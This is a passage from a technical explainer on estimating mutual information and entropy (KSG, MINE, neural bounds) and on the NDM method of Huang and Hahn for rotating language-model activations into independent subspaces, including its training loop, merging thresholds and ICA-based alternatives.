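They also tried putting the logarithm back, but it didn't help in preliminary experiments or in the toy networks. They don't explain why, but exact repeats are a likely reason. Each group in those networks is inactive a quarter of the time, so in a correct block a quarter of the points lie exactly at the origin. The distance between any two of these points is zero, and a single zero makes the mean log distance −∞. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024) notes that −∞ is the correct entropy for a distribution with probability concentrated at single points, but that repeats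 can badly bias an estimate unless one adds noise or handles them some other way. Near-repeats also cause trouble, because the slope of ln ε is 1/ε. When the rotation is optimized, a pair at distance 0.001 therefore gets a thousand times the weight of a pair at distance 1, whereas plain distances weight both equally.

One could also take the logarithm after averaging and minimize d₁ ln m₁ + … + d_S ln m_S. This restores the factor d and stays finite unless every distance in a block is zero, but it would still measure Rényi entropies. Huang and Hahn report trying the logarithm of individual distances, but not this version.

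### The KSG estimator for pairs of blocks

Huang and Hahn use the KSG estimator, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, to measure how dependent each pair of blocks still is and to decide which blocks NDM should merge.

The obvious approach would be to estimate h(X), h(Y) and h(X, Y) separately and combine them. But a point's k-th neighbour is farther away in the joint space than in either block, so the three estimates would use balls of different sizes. Their errors would differ and would not cancel. KSG uses the same distance in all three spaces:

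1. Define the distance between two points in the joint space as the larger of their distances in X and in Y.
2. For each point i, find the distance ε to its k-th nearest neighbour in the joint space.
3. Count the other points that are closer than ε in X alone, and call the number n_x. Count those closer than ε in Y alone, and call it n_y.
4. Average over all points to get

I(X; Y) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − mean of [ψ(n_x + 1) + ψ(n_y + 1)].

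The formula comes from applying the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator to each space. In the joint space, ε is the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. It is roughly the distance to the (n_x + 1)-th nearest neighbour in X and to the (n_y + 1)-th in Y. The joint estimate contains (d_X + d_Y) ln ε, and the separate estimates contain d_X ln ε and d_Y ln ε, so these terms cancel when the joint estimate is subtracted from the sum of the separate ones. The ball volumes also cancel, leaving only the counts.

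If the blocks X and Y are independent, and 1% of points are close to point i in each, only about 0.01% are close in both. If many more are close in both, the blocks share information.

KSG is most accurate near independence. Kraskov and colleagues found that the estimate was zero, apart from random fluctuations, for every pair of independent variables they tried, even in small samples. They conjecture that this holds in general but have no proof. They recommend k between 2 and 4 for measuring dependence, and a much larger k, up to about N/2, for testing whether the variables are dependent at all. They add noise of about 10⁻¹⁰ to data with repeated values to break ties.

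**The ceiling.** The estimate has a maximum that depends on the sample size. At least k − 1 points are closer than ε in each block, so n_x + 1 and n_y + 1 are never below k. Putting k in their place gives

I(X; Y) ≤ ψ(N) − ψ(k).

With 10,000 samples, the ceiling is about 9.8 nats for k = 1 and 8.3 for k = 3. Reaching 20 nats with k = 1 would take about 270 million samples. *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) proves a similar limit for a second version of KSG, which uses separate distances for X and Y. The number of samples this version requires also grows exponentially with the mutual information.

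Gao and colleagues trace the failure to the assumption of constant density. If Y is almost a function of X, the points lie along a thin curve that fills only a small part of the square around each point. Their correction fits a rotated rectangle to the nearest neighbours and uses its area instead of the square's. On simulated curves with 5,000 samples, the corrected estimate kept rising as the noise shrank, while the KSG estimate levelled off. The correction assumes that the data are locally close to linear.

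In high dimensions, the KSG estimate can be far too low even when the true value is below the ceiling. Suppose two blocks each have 64 Gaussian coordinates, and each coordinate has a correlation of 0.5 with its partner in the other block. The true mutual information is 64 × 0.144 = 9.2 nats. With 10,000 samples, the KSG estimate would be a little under 2 nats, according to a rough calculation that treats squared distances as Gaussian. The estimate is low because even a point's nearest neighbour in the joint space is far away, so many other points are just as close in each block, and the neighbour counts reflect little of the dependence.

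Kraskov and colleagues got accurate results in high dimension when one of the two variables was a single number. They warn that the first version of KSG, which Huang and Hahn use, can have severe systematic errors in very high dimension, and they recommend the second version for those cases. Huang and Hahn found that the estimates usually worked well in the toy networks, but the blocks began with only two dimensions. A low estimate between two 64-dimensional blocks is much weaker evidence of independence than a low estimate in the toy networks.

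KSG also extends to any number of blocks, so it could estimate total correlation directly. However, this requires finding nearest neighbours in the full activation space, which has 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small.

Changes in total correlation can be easier to measure than its level. Kraskov and colleagues applied ICA to eight channels of an electrocardiogram from a pregnant woman, then rotated pairs of outputs to reduce their estimated total correlation further. The estimate fell from 1.78 to 1.16 nats with the first version of KSG, and from 2.26 to 1.62 with the second. The two versions' estimates of the level differ by almost half a nat, but their estimates of the reduction are within 0.03 nats of each other.

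### Neural estimators and the limits of measurement

Neural estimators replace neighbour counts with a trained network. The best known is MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation), which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018. It relies on an inequality that holds for any bounded function f:

I(X; Y) ≥ E_joint[f(x, y)] − ln E_product[exp f(x, y)].

The first average is over real pairs, and the second is over pairs in which x and y come from different samples. The two sides are equal when f is the logarithm of the ratio of the joint density to the product of the marginals. MINE uses a network as f and trains it to maximize the right-hand side. A search can also train the rotation to lower the estimate while the network is trained to raise it.

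The average of exponentials is hard to estimate because rare pairs can dominate it. Suppose f is 30 for one shuffled pair in a billion and 0 for the rest. The second term is then about 9.3 nats. A sample of a million pairs will almost certainly miss the rare one and give an estimate of 0, so MINE would overestimate the bound by about 9.3 nats.

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on any method that estimates a lower bound on mutual information from N samples. If the bound holds with 99% confidence for every distribution, and N is at least 50, then the method will return a value no higher than 2 ln N + 5 at least 96% of the time. This limit is 23.4 nats for 10,000 samples and 32.6 for a million. They also found an error in the MINE paper's proof that a moderate number of samples is enough.

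Their proof considers a variable with a vast number of rare values. A sample will probably contain none of them twice, so it will look just like a sample from a distribution with only about N² rare values, whose entropy is around 2 ln N at most. A lower bound guaranteed for both distributions cannot exceed the smaller entropy. Mutual information between discrete variables cannot exceed the entropy of either one, so lower bounds on it have the same limit. The result extends to continuous variables if their ranges are divided into cells.

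This limit matters for activations because, at fine resolution, almost any two blocks each identify the text. Their mutual information is then too large to certify from a sample of realistic size without assumptions about the distribution. But the theorem only limits guaranteed lower bounds, so it doesn't rule out good estimates for distributions with a known or simple form.

McAllester and Stratos propose fitting one model to X alone and another to X given Y. The *cross-entropy* of a fitted density q is the average of −ln q over the true distribution, and it is never below the true entropy. Subtracting the second model's cross-entropy from the first's estimates the mutual information between X and Y. This estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound, but in their synthetic experiments it outperformed the methods based on lower bounds.

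Cross-entropy also suits a search over rotations, which needs only the sum of the block entropies. Fitting a density model to each block gives an upper bound on that sum, and the search can lower the bound by improving either the models or the rotation. McAllester and Stratos show that their limit does not apply to upper bounds of this kind. The result still depends on the models, because a rotation with low block entropies can score badly if its blocks are hard to fit.

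Applied work in 2026 still uses KSG. *Information Propagation and Encoding in Solids* (2026) chose it as a compromise between complexity and accuracy. Kashyap, Schuller and Pathirana (2026), in *Quantifying Dimensional Independence in Speech*, ran it alongside MINE and a neural upper bound called CLUB, on groups of 9 to 33 acoustic features with 500 samples per data set. The average results, in nats, were:

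| Pair of feature groups | MINE (lower bound) | CLUB (upper bound) | KSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional and linguistic | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Emotional and pathological | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Linguistic and pathological | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Voice source and vocal tract | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

Kashyap and colleagues treat KSG as confirmation of the neural estimates, but the KSG estimates are higher than CLUB's supposed upper bound for all four pairs. CLUB is a true upper bound only if its model of one group given the other is exact, and they used a Gaussian model with no correlations between features. Either CLUB is too low or KSG is too high, and we can't tell which from these estimates alone.

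Shuffled data can help settle such cases. If you pair each sample of one block with a random sample of the other, the true mutual information is zero, and any estimate above zero is error. Kraskov and colleagues discuss such a test on gene-expression data with about 300 samples, where KSG with k near 50 could detect dependence in all four pairs they examined. For blocks of activations, an estimate of 0.2 nats is evidence of dependence only if shuffled copies of the same blocks reliably give lower estimates.

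## Searching for the rotation

A rotation of GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional activations has 294,528 free parameters, too many to try every combination. NDM starts from one rotation and improves it by gradient descent, which changes all the parameters a little at each step to lower the loss. Older ICA algorithms rotate two coordinates at a time, and some ISA methods run ICA first and then sort its outputs into blocks.

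### NDM's training loop

Huang and Hahn start with the identity matrix as R, so the first blocks are just consecutive runs of the network's own coordinates. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 128 activations from a stored buffer and rotate them with R.
2. Go through a large pool of other activations in chunks, rotating these too. In every block, find the nearest neighbour of each activation in the batch. This step does not track gradients, the derivatives of the loss with respect to R.
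3. Rotate the chosen neighbours again, this time tracking gradients, and recompute their distances from the batch activations in each block.
4. Average these distances over the batch and the blocks to get the loss.
5. Update R to lower the loss while keeping it orthogonal, and discard the batch.

Searching for nearest neighbours without tracking gradients saves a lot of memory. With 24 blocks and the largest pool, step 2 computes about 1.26 billion distances, but only 3,072 of them are between nearest neighbours and affect the loss. A very small change in R doesn't change which point is nearest (unless two are tied), so the gradient is the same as if the program had tracked every distance.

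A rotation preserves the distance between two activations in the full space, so bringing them closer in one block must push them apart in others. The loss can still fall because an activation usually has different neighbours in different blocks. Suppose one block mostly holds the current token and another the position, but the token block still contains some information about position. In the token block, an activation for "the" at position 12 may have a neighbour that is also for "the" but at position 400. Moving the remaining position information into the position block brings these two activations closer in the token block and pushes them further apart in the position block. The increased distance does not raise the loss, because each activation's neighbours in the position block come from nearby positions.

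An ordinary gradient step would change each entry of R separately, so R would stop being orthogonal. The search could then shrink all the distances by shrinking R. Huang and Hahn prevent this with a parametrization that keeps R orthogonal, of the kind PyTorch provides. One standard version writes R as exp(A), the matrix exponential of an antisymmetric matrix A, in which each entry is minus its mirror image across the diagonal. Then Rᵀ = exp(−A), so RᵀR = I for any such A, and the optimizer can freely change the 294,528 numbers above A's diagonal. This version leaves out reflections, which aren't needed because flipping the sign of a coordinate changes no distances.

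### Settings and cost

For GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn used Euclidean distance and the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.0003, starting with 24 blocks of 32 dimensions each. The block sizes stay fixed for the first 10,000 or 20,000 steps, then the algorithm begins to merge blocks that still share too much information. The largest pool had 409,600 activations. The table shows roughly how long it took to train one partition with that pool on a single H100 GPU.

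| Model | Dimensions | Starting block size | Training steps | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 32 | 80,000 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 64 | 80,000 | 8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 72 | 50,000 | 8 |

Each partition covers the activations at only one point in the network, so finding one for each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers would take about a day. Tuning adds to that time. Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of settings on each of four layers, which required 96 rotations.

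They scored each setting by how concentrated the effect of changing one piece of information was in a few blocks. With the merging settings of the best run, pools of 16,384, 81,920 and 409,600 activations scored 0.63, 0.65 and 0.71. With one other combination of merging settings, the score fell from 0.66 to 0.63 when the pool was larger. Longer training helped more consistently: with the largest pool, doubling the number of steps between merges raised the score at all four merging thresholds they tried. They could not train for even longer, so 0.71 may not be the limit of the method.

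Replacing Euclidean distance with a distance based on the angle between activations lowered the best score to 0.68. This version also needed a weight for each block in proportion to its dimension, because angles, unlike Euclidean distances, don't tend to grow with the size of the block. Without the weights, the search improved the small blocks and neglected the large ones.

### Recovering the groups in toy networks

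Huang and Hahn first tested the search on their toy networks, where they knew the true feature groups. They used a simpler loop with two-dimensional starting blocks, and looked for neighbours only within the batch. The table gives the mean neighbour distance in two networks with 12 dimensions, first while some blocks mixed features from different groups and then after every block contained features from only one group. The number of candidates includes the point itself.

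| Network | Candidates | Some blocks mixed | All blocks pure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups of 20 features | 4 | 0.212 | 0.194 |
| Two groups of 20 features | 1,024 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| Groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 | 4 | 0.340 | 0.322 |
| Groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 | 1,024 | 0.016 | 0.004 |

The search trained on nearest-neighbour distances with four candidates, which fell by only 5 to 8% as the blocks became pure. With so few candidates, even a point in a pure block is usually far from its nearest neighbour, whatever the rotation. The distances with 1,024 candidates fell by 64 to 75%, so they show much more clearly whether a block is still mixed.

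The rotation often got stuck with a block that mixed two groups. Neither more training nor different optimizer settings helped, so Huang and Hahn added a way to restart part of the search:

1. Find the block with the largest loss, using 1,024 candidates.
2. Choose a second block at random, favouring blocks that have a large loss themselves and share a lot of information with the first.
3. Multiply the rows of R for these two blocks by a random orthogonal matrix.

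This scrambles the two blocks together without changing the others, and R stays orthogonal. The search remixed blocks every 3,000 steps during the first 60,000 steps, before any merging. In both 12-dimensional networks, the final partition had the right number of blocks with the right sizes. Remixing worked less well in larger networks, with 160 features in 32 dimensions and 400 features in 64. Their final partitions were close to the true ones, but a few blocks still mixed groups.

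Remixing did not help in preliminary tests on language models, so Huang and Hahn left it out. The true groups in a language model are unknown, which makes it hard to tell whether a search is stuck. Results from a variant of NDM that splits the space into two blocks of unequal size suggest that the search can get stuck. Putting the smaller block first or second should not change the global minimum, because a rotation can swap the coordinates, yet the two orders gave quite different results.

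The starting point may therefore matter. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, cutting the original coordinates into blocks already gave many fairly independent blocks, so the network's own coordinates are not a neutral starting point. Training the rotation still substantially reduced the estimated mutual information between blocks in Qwen2.5-1.5B, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B.

The small transformers that Shai and colleagues trained on five hidden processes would be a useful test of NDM, because they are closer to language models than the toy networks are. Shai and colleagues located each process's subspace by varying one process at a time and taking the main directions in which the activations changed. NDM's result could be compared with these subspaces.

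### False minima and true local minima

A wrong rotation sometimes scores well only because it lines up a few sample points by chance. Learned-Miller and Fisher call this a false minimum. They make it less likely by using wider spacings and adding noisy copies of each point.

For whitened data, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.35 with fewer than 1,000 samples and 0.175 with more. The noise smooths the estimate without changing the correct rotation. Independent sources stay independent when independent Gaussian noise of equal variance is added to each, so the correct rotation still has zero total correlation. The noisy copies were necessary even with 4,000 points, the largest sample tested.

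NDM is less prone to false minima. Two points coincide in a 32-dimensional block only if all 32 coordinates match, which is much rarer than a match on one axis. Because the loss uses distances rather than their logarithms, a single coincidence barely changes it. The batch also changes at every step, so an accidental alignment in one batch soon disappears.

True local minima are harder to avoid because they remain even with unlimited data. Suppose two independent sources each have two narrow peaks, at −1 and +1, so the data form four clusters at the corners of a square. On the correct axes, each coordinate has two peaks, which contribute 1 bit of entropy. At most other angles, each coordinate has four peaks, which contribute 2 bits. At 45 degrees, two of the clusters share a position on each axis, so each coordinate has three peaks, which contribute 1.5 bits. The entropy is therefore lower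 at 45 degrees than at the angles around it, and a gradient search that starts at 40 degrees will probably end up at 45 degrees.

Learned-Miller and Fisher avoid this problem by trying 150 evenly spaced angles between 0 and 90 degrees and keeping the best. Using more angles made no noticeable difference. On pairs of sources from 18 different distributions, with 1,000 samples each, their method had an average error of 2.6 on the scale they used. The best competing algorithm had an average error of 3.3, and the widely used FastICA had 6.1.

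With more than two dimensions, there are too many combinations of angles to try them all, so the search optimizes one pair of coordinates at a time and goes through all the pairs repeatedly. In tests with up to 16 dimensions, about as many rounds as dimensions gave good results. For 16 dimensions, that means 120 pairs, 150 angles per pair and 16 rounds, or 288,000 evaluations. The same procedure in 768 dimensions would need about 34 billion, each on the full sample. Pairs with no coordinate in common can be optimized in parallel, because each rotation changes only two of the entropies. But finding the best angle for every pair doesn't guarantee the best rotation overall.

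### Adversarial and prediction-based searches

Huang and Hahn also tried two objectives that don't use neighbour distances, each for a split into two blocks of fixed size. For one, they trained MINE's network to raise the estimated mutual information and the rotation to lower it. They checked progress with the KSG estimator and found no significant fall in mutual information.

They suggest that the problem may have been the optimization rather than the objective, but the objective also has a weakness. MINE's estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information, so lowering it doesn't guarantee that the mutual information falls. The rotation can lower the estimate by changing the dependence into a form that MINE's network hasn't yet learned to detect. NDM's loss is safer in this respect because reducing it lowers an upper bound on the estimated sum of entropies.

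For the other objective, they trained two networks to predict each block from the other, and trained the rotation to maximize the squared prediction errors. This worked better than MINE, but the final mutual information was still much higher than with the variant of NDM that splits the space in two, and training was harder.

Even perfect prediction networks would miss some kinds of dependence. Suppose y equals x or −x, depending on a coin flip. The prediction of y from x with the smallest squared error is always 0, as it would be if the two were unrelated, even though x determines the absolute value of y. Squared error also depends on scale, so strong dependence in directions with little variance barely affects it.

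### Running ICA first and grouping the coordinates

ICA needs only the entropies of single coordinates, which are much easier to estimate than those of whole blocks. *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions* started from the observation that, in earlier computer experiments, general ISA algorithms did no better than ICA followed by regrouping, and sometimes did worse. Cardoso had noticed in 1998 that this shortcut could work.

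The theorem applies to whitened data with independent blocks. If the blocks satisfy a condition on their entropies, and the sum of coordinate entropies has a minimum, then it is enough to look for the ISA solution in the form

W_ISA = P W_ICA,

where W_ICA is the rotation found by ICA and P only reorders its coordinates. The condition is the one from the discussion of uniqueness, that the entropy along any direction in a block is at least a weighted average of its coordinate entropies. The proof shows that no rotation can beat the sources' own coordinates:

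1. Each coordinate y after a rotation is a weighted sum of source coordinates, and the squared weights add up to 1. Collecting the terms from each block gives y = c₁v₁ + … + c_Sv_S, where v_s is the value along one direction in block s, and the squares of the c's also add up to 1.
2. The v's are independent, so the entropy power inequality applies. It states that exp(2h) for a sum of independent variables is at least the sum of their separate values of exp(2h). It follows that h(y) ≥ c₁²h(v₁) + … + c_S²h(v_S).
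3. By the condition, each h(v_s) is at least a weighted average of the coordinate entropies in its block. So h(y) is at least a weighted average of all the source coordinates' entropies, with the squared weights from step 1.
4. Add this up over all the rotated coordinates. The squared entries in each column of an orthogonal matrix add up to 1, so every source coordinate counts exactly once. The sum of the rotated coordinates' entropies is therefore never below the sum for the sources.

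This puts the correct coordinates among the minima of the ICA objective, but an ICA algorithm may still stop at a local minimum or at a wrong rotation that has the same objective value as the correct one.

Szabó and colleagues list three kinds of block for which the theorem holds:

- Blocks of any size whose density, after whitening, is the same in every direction, like the disc discussed earlier.
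- Two-dimensional blocks whose density stays the same after a 90-degree turn. If one direction has the lowest entropy, so does the direction perpendicular to it, and the two can serve as axes.
- Two-dimensional blocks whose coordinates are only weakly dependent, by a criterion due to Takano. They knew of no version for more dimensions.

The blocks can have different sizes, and the paper also proves a version for complex numbers. Póczos and colleagues report that the shortcut worked in several algorithms, even without a proof for general sources.

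The condition can fail for the exclusive features that Huang and Hahn expect. For example, three equally common features might lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with exactly one active at a time, varying strengths and a little noise. Along a direction perpendicular to one feature, a third of the points lie close to zero, so the entropy is low. There are three such directions, 60 degrees apart. No two are perpendicular, so at most one can be an axis. For the condition to hold along the others, both axes would need to have this lowest entropy too, which is impossible.

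ICA can still work in this case. With two independent groups of this kind, at most a ninth of the points lie close to zero along a direction that mixes the groups, because both groups have to contribute almost nothing at once. If the noise is low enough, coordinates that keep the groups apart therefore have the lowest sum of entropies. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the shortcut may still work for networks with exclusive features even when the condition fails.

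There are more than 10⁸⁰⁰ ways to sort 768 coordinates into 12 blocks of 64, so grouping them requires a separate search. Póczos and colleagues estimate the dependence between every pair of ICA coordinates and use these estimates as link strengths in a network. A clustering algorithm then cuts the weak links and keeps strongly linked coordinates together.

In a simulation with 30,000 samples, this method recovered ten sources of two to five dimensions each. It was also applied to 4,800 computer-generated face images, first compressed to 60 dimensions. The method was set to find four groups, which corresponded mostly to the mouth, the eyebrows, the profile and the eyes.

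### ICA on language models

*ICA Lens* carries out the first half of this approach on its three language models with FastICA, which repeatedly adjusts all the directions to make the data along them less Gaussian. The usual stopping rule requires every direction to settle, so a few that keep moving can make an entire layer fail. The paper also accepts a layer if 95% of its directions have settled, and marks the remaining directions as unstable. With activations scaled to length 1, this raised the number of accepted GPT-2 layers from 8 to 10 out of 12.

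If a layer still fails, the procedure halves the number of directions and tries again. The resulting directions can still be useful for interpretation, but they no longer cover the whole space, so grouping them would not give a complete partition.

Many of the directions have clear meanings. Annotators examined 150 at random across the three models and labelled 127 with high confidence. One responded to the word "after", another to academic citations and a third to the language of video games. The most common type responded to a single word and made up 54 of the 150. The least Gaussian directions also tended to need the least context to activate, so a search for non-Gaussian directions may favour individual words over broader topics.

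*ICA Lens* interprets the directions one at a time and does not sort them into blocks. Sorting them by comparing pairs could be difficult if many of them stand for single values of the same variable. Suppose a variable has 100 equally common values, each with its own on/off coordinate. Any two of these coordinates share only about 0.0001 bits, because both are nearly always off, and an estimate from a realistic sample could easily miss that. But the total correlation of all 100 is about 1.4 bits. A method that compares only pairs could therefore split the values of one variable across several blocks, even if ICA had found a separate coordinate for each value.

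## Choosing the number and size of the subspaces

A search over rotations needs a list of block sizes, but minimizing total correlation cannot determine them. Merging two blocks never raises total correlation, so minimizing it favors fewer, larger blocks.

### Why one big block always wins

Suppose you merge blocks A and B and leave the rotation as it is. In the sum of block entropies, h(A, B) replaces h(A) + h(B), and nothing else changes. Therefore

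TC before merging − TC after merging = h(A) + h(B) − h(A, B) = I(A; B).

Merging two subspaces reduces total correlation by the mutual information between them. *MIC* (Kraskov and Grassberger, 2008) calls this the grouping property and uses it to build clusters of dependent variables. Mutual information is never negative, so each merge lowers total correlation or leaves it unchanged, and a single subspace with all the dimensions scores zero. Retraining the rotation after a merge doesn't favor the smaller subspaces, because the old rotation is still available and scores at least as well after the merge as before.

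To stop merging subspaces earlier, a method has to add a penalty for merging. This penalty must come from outside total correlation, which has no term for how hard a block is to interpret.

### NDM's merging rule

Huang and Hahn set the price with a threshold. Their procedure works like this:

1. Start with small blocks of equal size and train the rotation. In GPT-2 Small the blocks have 32 dimensions, half as many as an attention head.
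2. Estimate the mutual information of every pair of blocks with the KSG estimator, and divide it by the sum of the two blocks' dimensions.
3. Merge the pairs above the threshold, starting with the highest. Skip any pair that includes a block already merged in this round, and make at most S/8 merges, where S is the current number of blocks.
4. Continue training, now looking for nearest neighbours within the merged blocks, and then return to step 2.
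5. Stop when no pair is above the threshold.

With 24 blocks there are 276 pairs to check, but the first round can merge only three of them. NDM never undoes a merge, so this limit lets the rotation remove some of the remaining dependence before more blocks merge.

Step 2 divides by dimension because large blocks can share more information simply by being large. Kraskov and Grassberger point out that a thousand shared bits is a lot for two variables of a thousand bits each, but very little for two variables of a billion bits. For discrete variables they divide the mutual information by the joint entropy. For continuous variables cut into small cells with sides of length Δ, the joint entropy is approximately (d_A + d_B) log(1/Δ), where d_A and d_B are the dimensions. The factor log(1/Δ) is the same for every pair, so they drop it and get

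I(A; B) / (d_A + d_B),

which is also the measure that NDM uses.

The rule worked well in the toy network with groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features. Before merging, the network's 12 dimensions formed six two-dimensional blocks. In two pairs of blocks, both blocks held features from the same group, and these pairs had normalized values of 0.55 and 0.49. The other 13 pairs were all below 0.03. Huang and Hahn used a threshold of 0.04, but any threshold between 0.03 and 0.49 would have selected the same two pairs. After merging, each group of 15 features had a four-dimensional block and each group of 5 had a two-dimensional block.

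### How much dependence the threshold allows

Huang and Hahn's best setting for GPT-2 Small also had a threshold of 0.04. At this threshold, two 32-dimensional blocks merge only if their estimated mutual information is above 0.04 × 64 = 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits. Identifying one of twelve equally common months takes 3.6 bits, so two blocks could both encode the month exactly and still stay separate. The subspaces that remain when NDM stops may therefore still be dependent, but less than the threshold.

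The allowance grows with block size. For two 128-dimensional blocks it is 10.2 nats, which is more than the KSG estimator can return from 10,000 samples. With that many samples, two such blocks could never merge, however dependent they were.

The total number of nats required to form a block also depends on the order of the merges. Joining four 32-dimensional blocks as two pairs, and then joining the pairs, requires 0.04 × (64 + 64 + 128) = 10.2 nats. Adding them one at a time requires 0.04 × (64 + 96 + 128) = 11.5 nats. A fixed penalty on block sizes would give the same total for both orders because the final block is the same. NDM's rule therefore doesn't minimize total correlation plus such a penalty.

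### Letting statistics set the price

Marrelec, Messé and Bellec (2015), in *A Bayesian alternative to mutual information for the hierarchical clustering*, derive a price for Gaussian variables by comparing two models of the data. In one model the groups A and B are independent, and in the other they may be correlated. The second model has d_A × d_B extra covariances, and for large samples each one costs ½ ln N, where N is the number of samples. The rule is therefore to merge only if

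N × I(A; B) > ½ × d_A × d_B × ln N.

This penalty doesn't depend on the order of the merges. In simulations with 6 to 40 variables, the rule performed well even compared with methods that were given the true number of groups.

Marrelec and colleagues also tested division by dimension on brain scans covering 82 regions, and got very large clusters that don't fit the known brain networks. Kraskov and Grassberger, however, found that their electrocardiogram clusters would have been much worse without the division. Estimation error may explain part of the difference. With the estimator that Marrelec and colleagues used, two unrelated groups appear to share about d_A × d_B/(2N) nats. For two groups of 20 regions and N = 205 samples, that is almost 1 nat. After division by the total dimension, the value is still 20 times as high as for two unrelated single regions. The KSG estimator tends to underestimate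 the information shared by large dependent blocks, so NDM is more likely to leave them separate.

The Gaussian rule would not suit activations, even if they were Gaussian, because it tests whether any dependence exists, and someone dividing up a network has to decide how much dependence is acceptable. With 10,000 samples, the rule merges two 32-dimensional blocks if their mutual information exceeds 0.47 nats, but with a million samples the threshold falls to 0.007 nats. Researchers can always collect more activations, so eventually any real dependence would trigger a merge and everything would end up in one block.

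*Multiple Independent Subspace Clusterings* (Wang, Wang et al., 2019) uses description length instead. The method starts from ICA coordinates, merges them step by step, and keeps the partition that needs the fewest bits to describe both the model and the data. The model takes more bits to describe when there are more blocks, and the data take essentially N times the sum of the block entropies. However, if the densities were known exactly, no merge would lengthen the description of the data and every merge would shorten the description of the model, so the shortest total description would again be a single block. The method can choose more than one block only because of errors in the estimated densities.

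### How the settings changed the number of blocks

Huang and Hahn varied the threshold, the number of training steps between merging rounds, and the size of the pool they searched for neighbours. Every run started with 24 blocks and ended with 5 to 19. The table lists the final number of blocks for layers 4, 6, 8 and 9 of GPT-2 Small, in that order.

| Threshold | Most that two starting blocks may share (nats) | Pool of 16,384, merging every 4,000 steps | Pool of 409,600, merging every 4,000 steps | Pool of 409,600, merging every 8,000 steps |
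|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.28 | 6, 8, 6, 5 | 5, 6, 5, 6 | 9, 9, 9, 9 |
| 0.03 | 1.92 | 9, 11, 11, 10 | 7, 9, 8, 10 | 9, 9, 9, 10 |
| 0.04 | 2.56 | 12, 13, 12, 14 | 10, 10, 12, 13 | 11, 11, 12, 13 |
| 0.05 | 3.20 | 14, 16, 17, 19 | 10, 13, 15, 16 | 12, 15, 14, 15 |

Raising the threshold from 0.02 to 0.05 at least doubled the number of blocks in both columns with the shorter interval. GPT-2 Small shows no sign of the wide gap that made the toy network easy to divide. If it had a natural number of subspaces that this procedure could detect, the number of blocks should have stayed the same over a range of thresholds.

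The limit on training time probably caused the row of nines, although it looks like such a plateau. Huang and Hahn allowed at most 100,000 steps and began merging after 20,000. A round every 8,000 steps allows ten rounds, at steps 24,000 to 96,000. If every round makes the maximum of S/8 merges, rounded down, the number of blocks goes from 24 to 21, 19, 17, 15, 14, 13, 12, 11, 10 and 9, so these runs could not reach fewer than nine. With a round every 4,000 steps, the same threshold gave five or six blocks.

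A larger pool usually led to more merging, even though it should give a better rotation. This may be because a better rotation gathers each large variable into a few blocks, which then share a lot of information and merge, as blocks from the same group did in the toy network.

Huang and Hahn chose their settings by how well the resulting blocks did on tests based on mechanisms that other researchers had already found in GPT-2 Small. Training the rotation needs no labels, but choosing the number of blocks this way requires some prior knowledge of the network. The best threshold also varied between models. A threshold of 0.02 worked best for Qwen2.5-1.5B, allowing two starting blocks to share up to 2.56 nats, while 0.01 worked best for Gemma-2-2B, allowing up to 1.44 nats.

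### Dependence among three or more blocks

NDM checks blocks in pairs, so it can miss dependence that involves three or more blocks. If three blocks are related like two bits and their exclusive-or, every pair has zero mutual information, so NDM would not merge them at any threshold.

Kraskov and Grassberger's procedure can reveal such cases because it keeps merging until only one cluster is left. It first joins two of the three variables, although they are independent, and then finds that the pair shares information with the third. The second merge therefore joins closer clusters than the first, when later merges should join more distant ones. Kraskov and Grassberger occasionally saw this in real data, but mostly attributed it to estimation errors or a poor choice of distance measure. NDM would miss the dependence because it would stop before the first of these merges.

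Weak dependencies between many pairs of blocks can also add up. In the earlier example of 12 blocks that each reveal the language of the text, every pair shares 1 bit, or 0.69 nats. This is well below the 5.12 nats that a threshold of 0.04 allows for 64-dimensional blocks, so NDM would not merge any of them, even though their total correlation is 11 bits.

Adding up the dependence with the chain rule would catch both examples, but in GPT-2 Small its largest comparison would involve all 768 dimensions.

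### Variables smaller than a starting block

NDM can enlarge blocks but never divides them. In GPT-2 Small, every final block therefore has a multiple of 32 dimensions. The best partition of layer 9 has one block of 128 dimensions, two of 96, four of 64 and six of 32.

Huang and Hahn think that language models very likely also use variables with only a few values, such as sentiment, and store them in tiny subspaces. A variable that needs two dimensions shares its block with 30 other dimensions. If a block contains two small independent variables, the training loss is the same whether or not they have separate axes, because rotating the coordinates inside the block doesn't change any distances there.

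Smaller starting blocks would help, but they would create more pairs to check. With two dimensions per block, GPT-2 Small would have 384 blocks and 73,536 pairs. A large variable would also be spread over many blocks, and any two of them might share too little information to be merged. Huang and Hahn consider the starting size very important but did not have the computing power to test it thoroughly.

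### Splitting instead of merging

They also tried a top-down procedure, which starts with the whole space and tries cutting it in two at several points, such as a quarter, half and three quarters of the dimensions. It trains a separate rotation for each cut and keeps the cut with the lowest normalized mutual information. It then repeats this within each part, using rotations that don't change the other part, and stops when every further cut would leave the two resulting parts too dependent.

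The result is a tree, which suits variables that have parts. Huang and Hahn give the example of token and position, which are nearly independent of each other. The token's subspace might divide further into the token itself and what the model knows about it, which would be less independent of each other. A tree lets you look at both levels of detail, while a single threshold gives only one.

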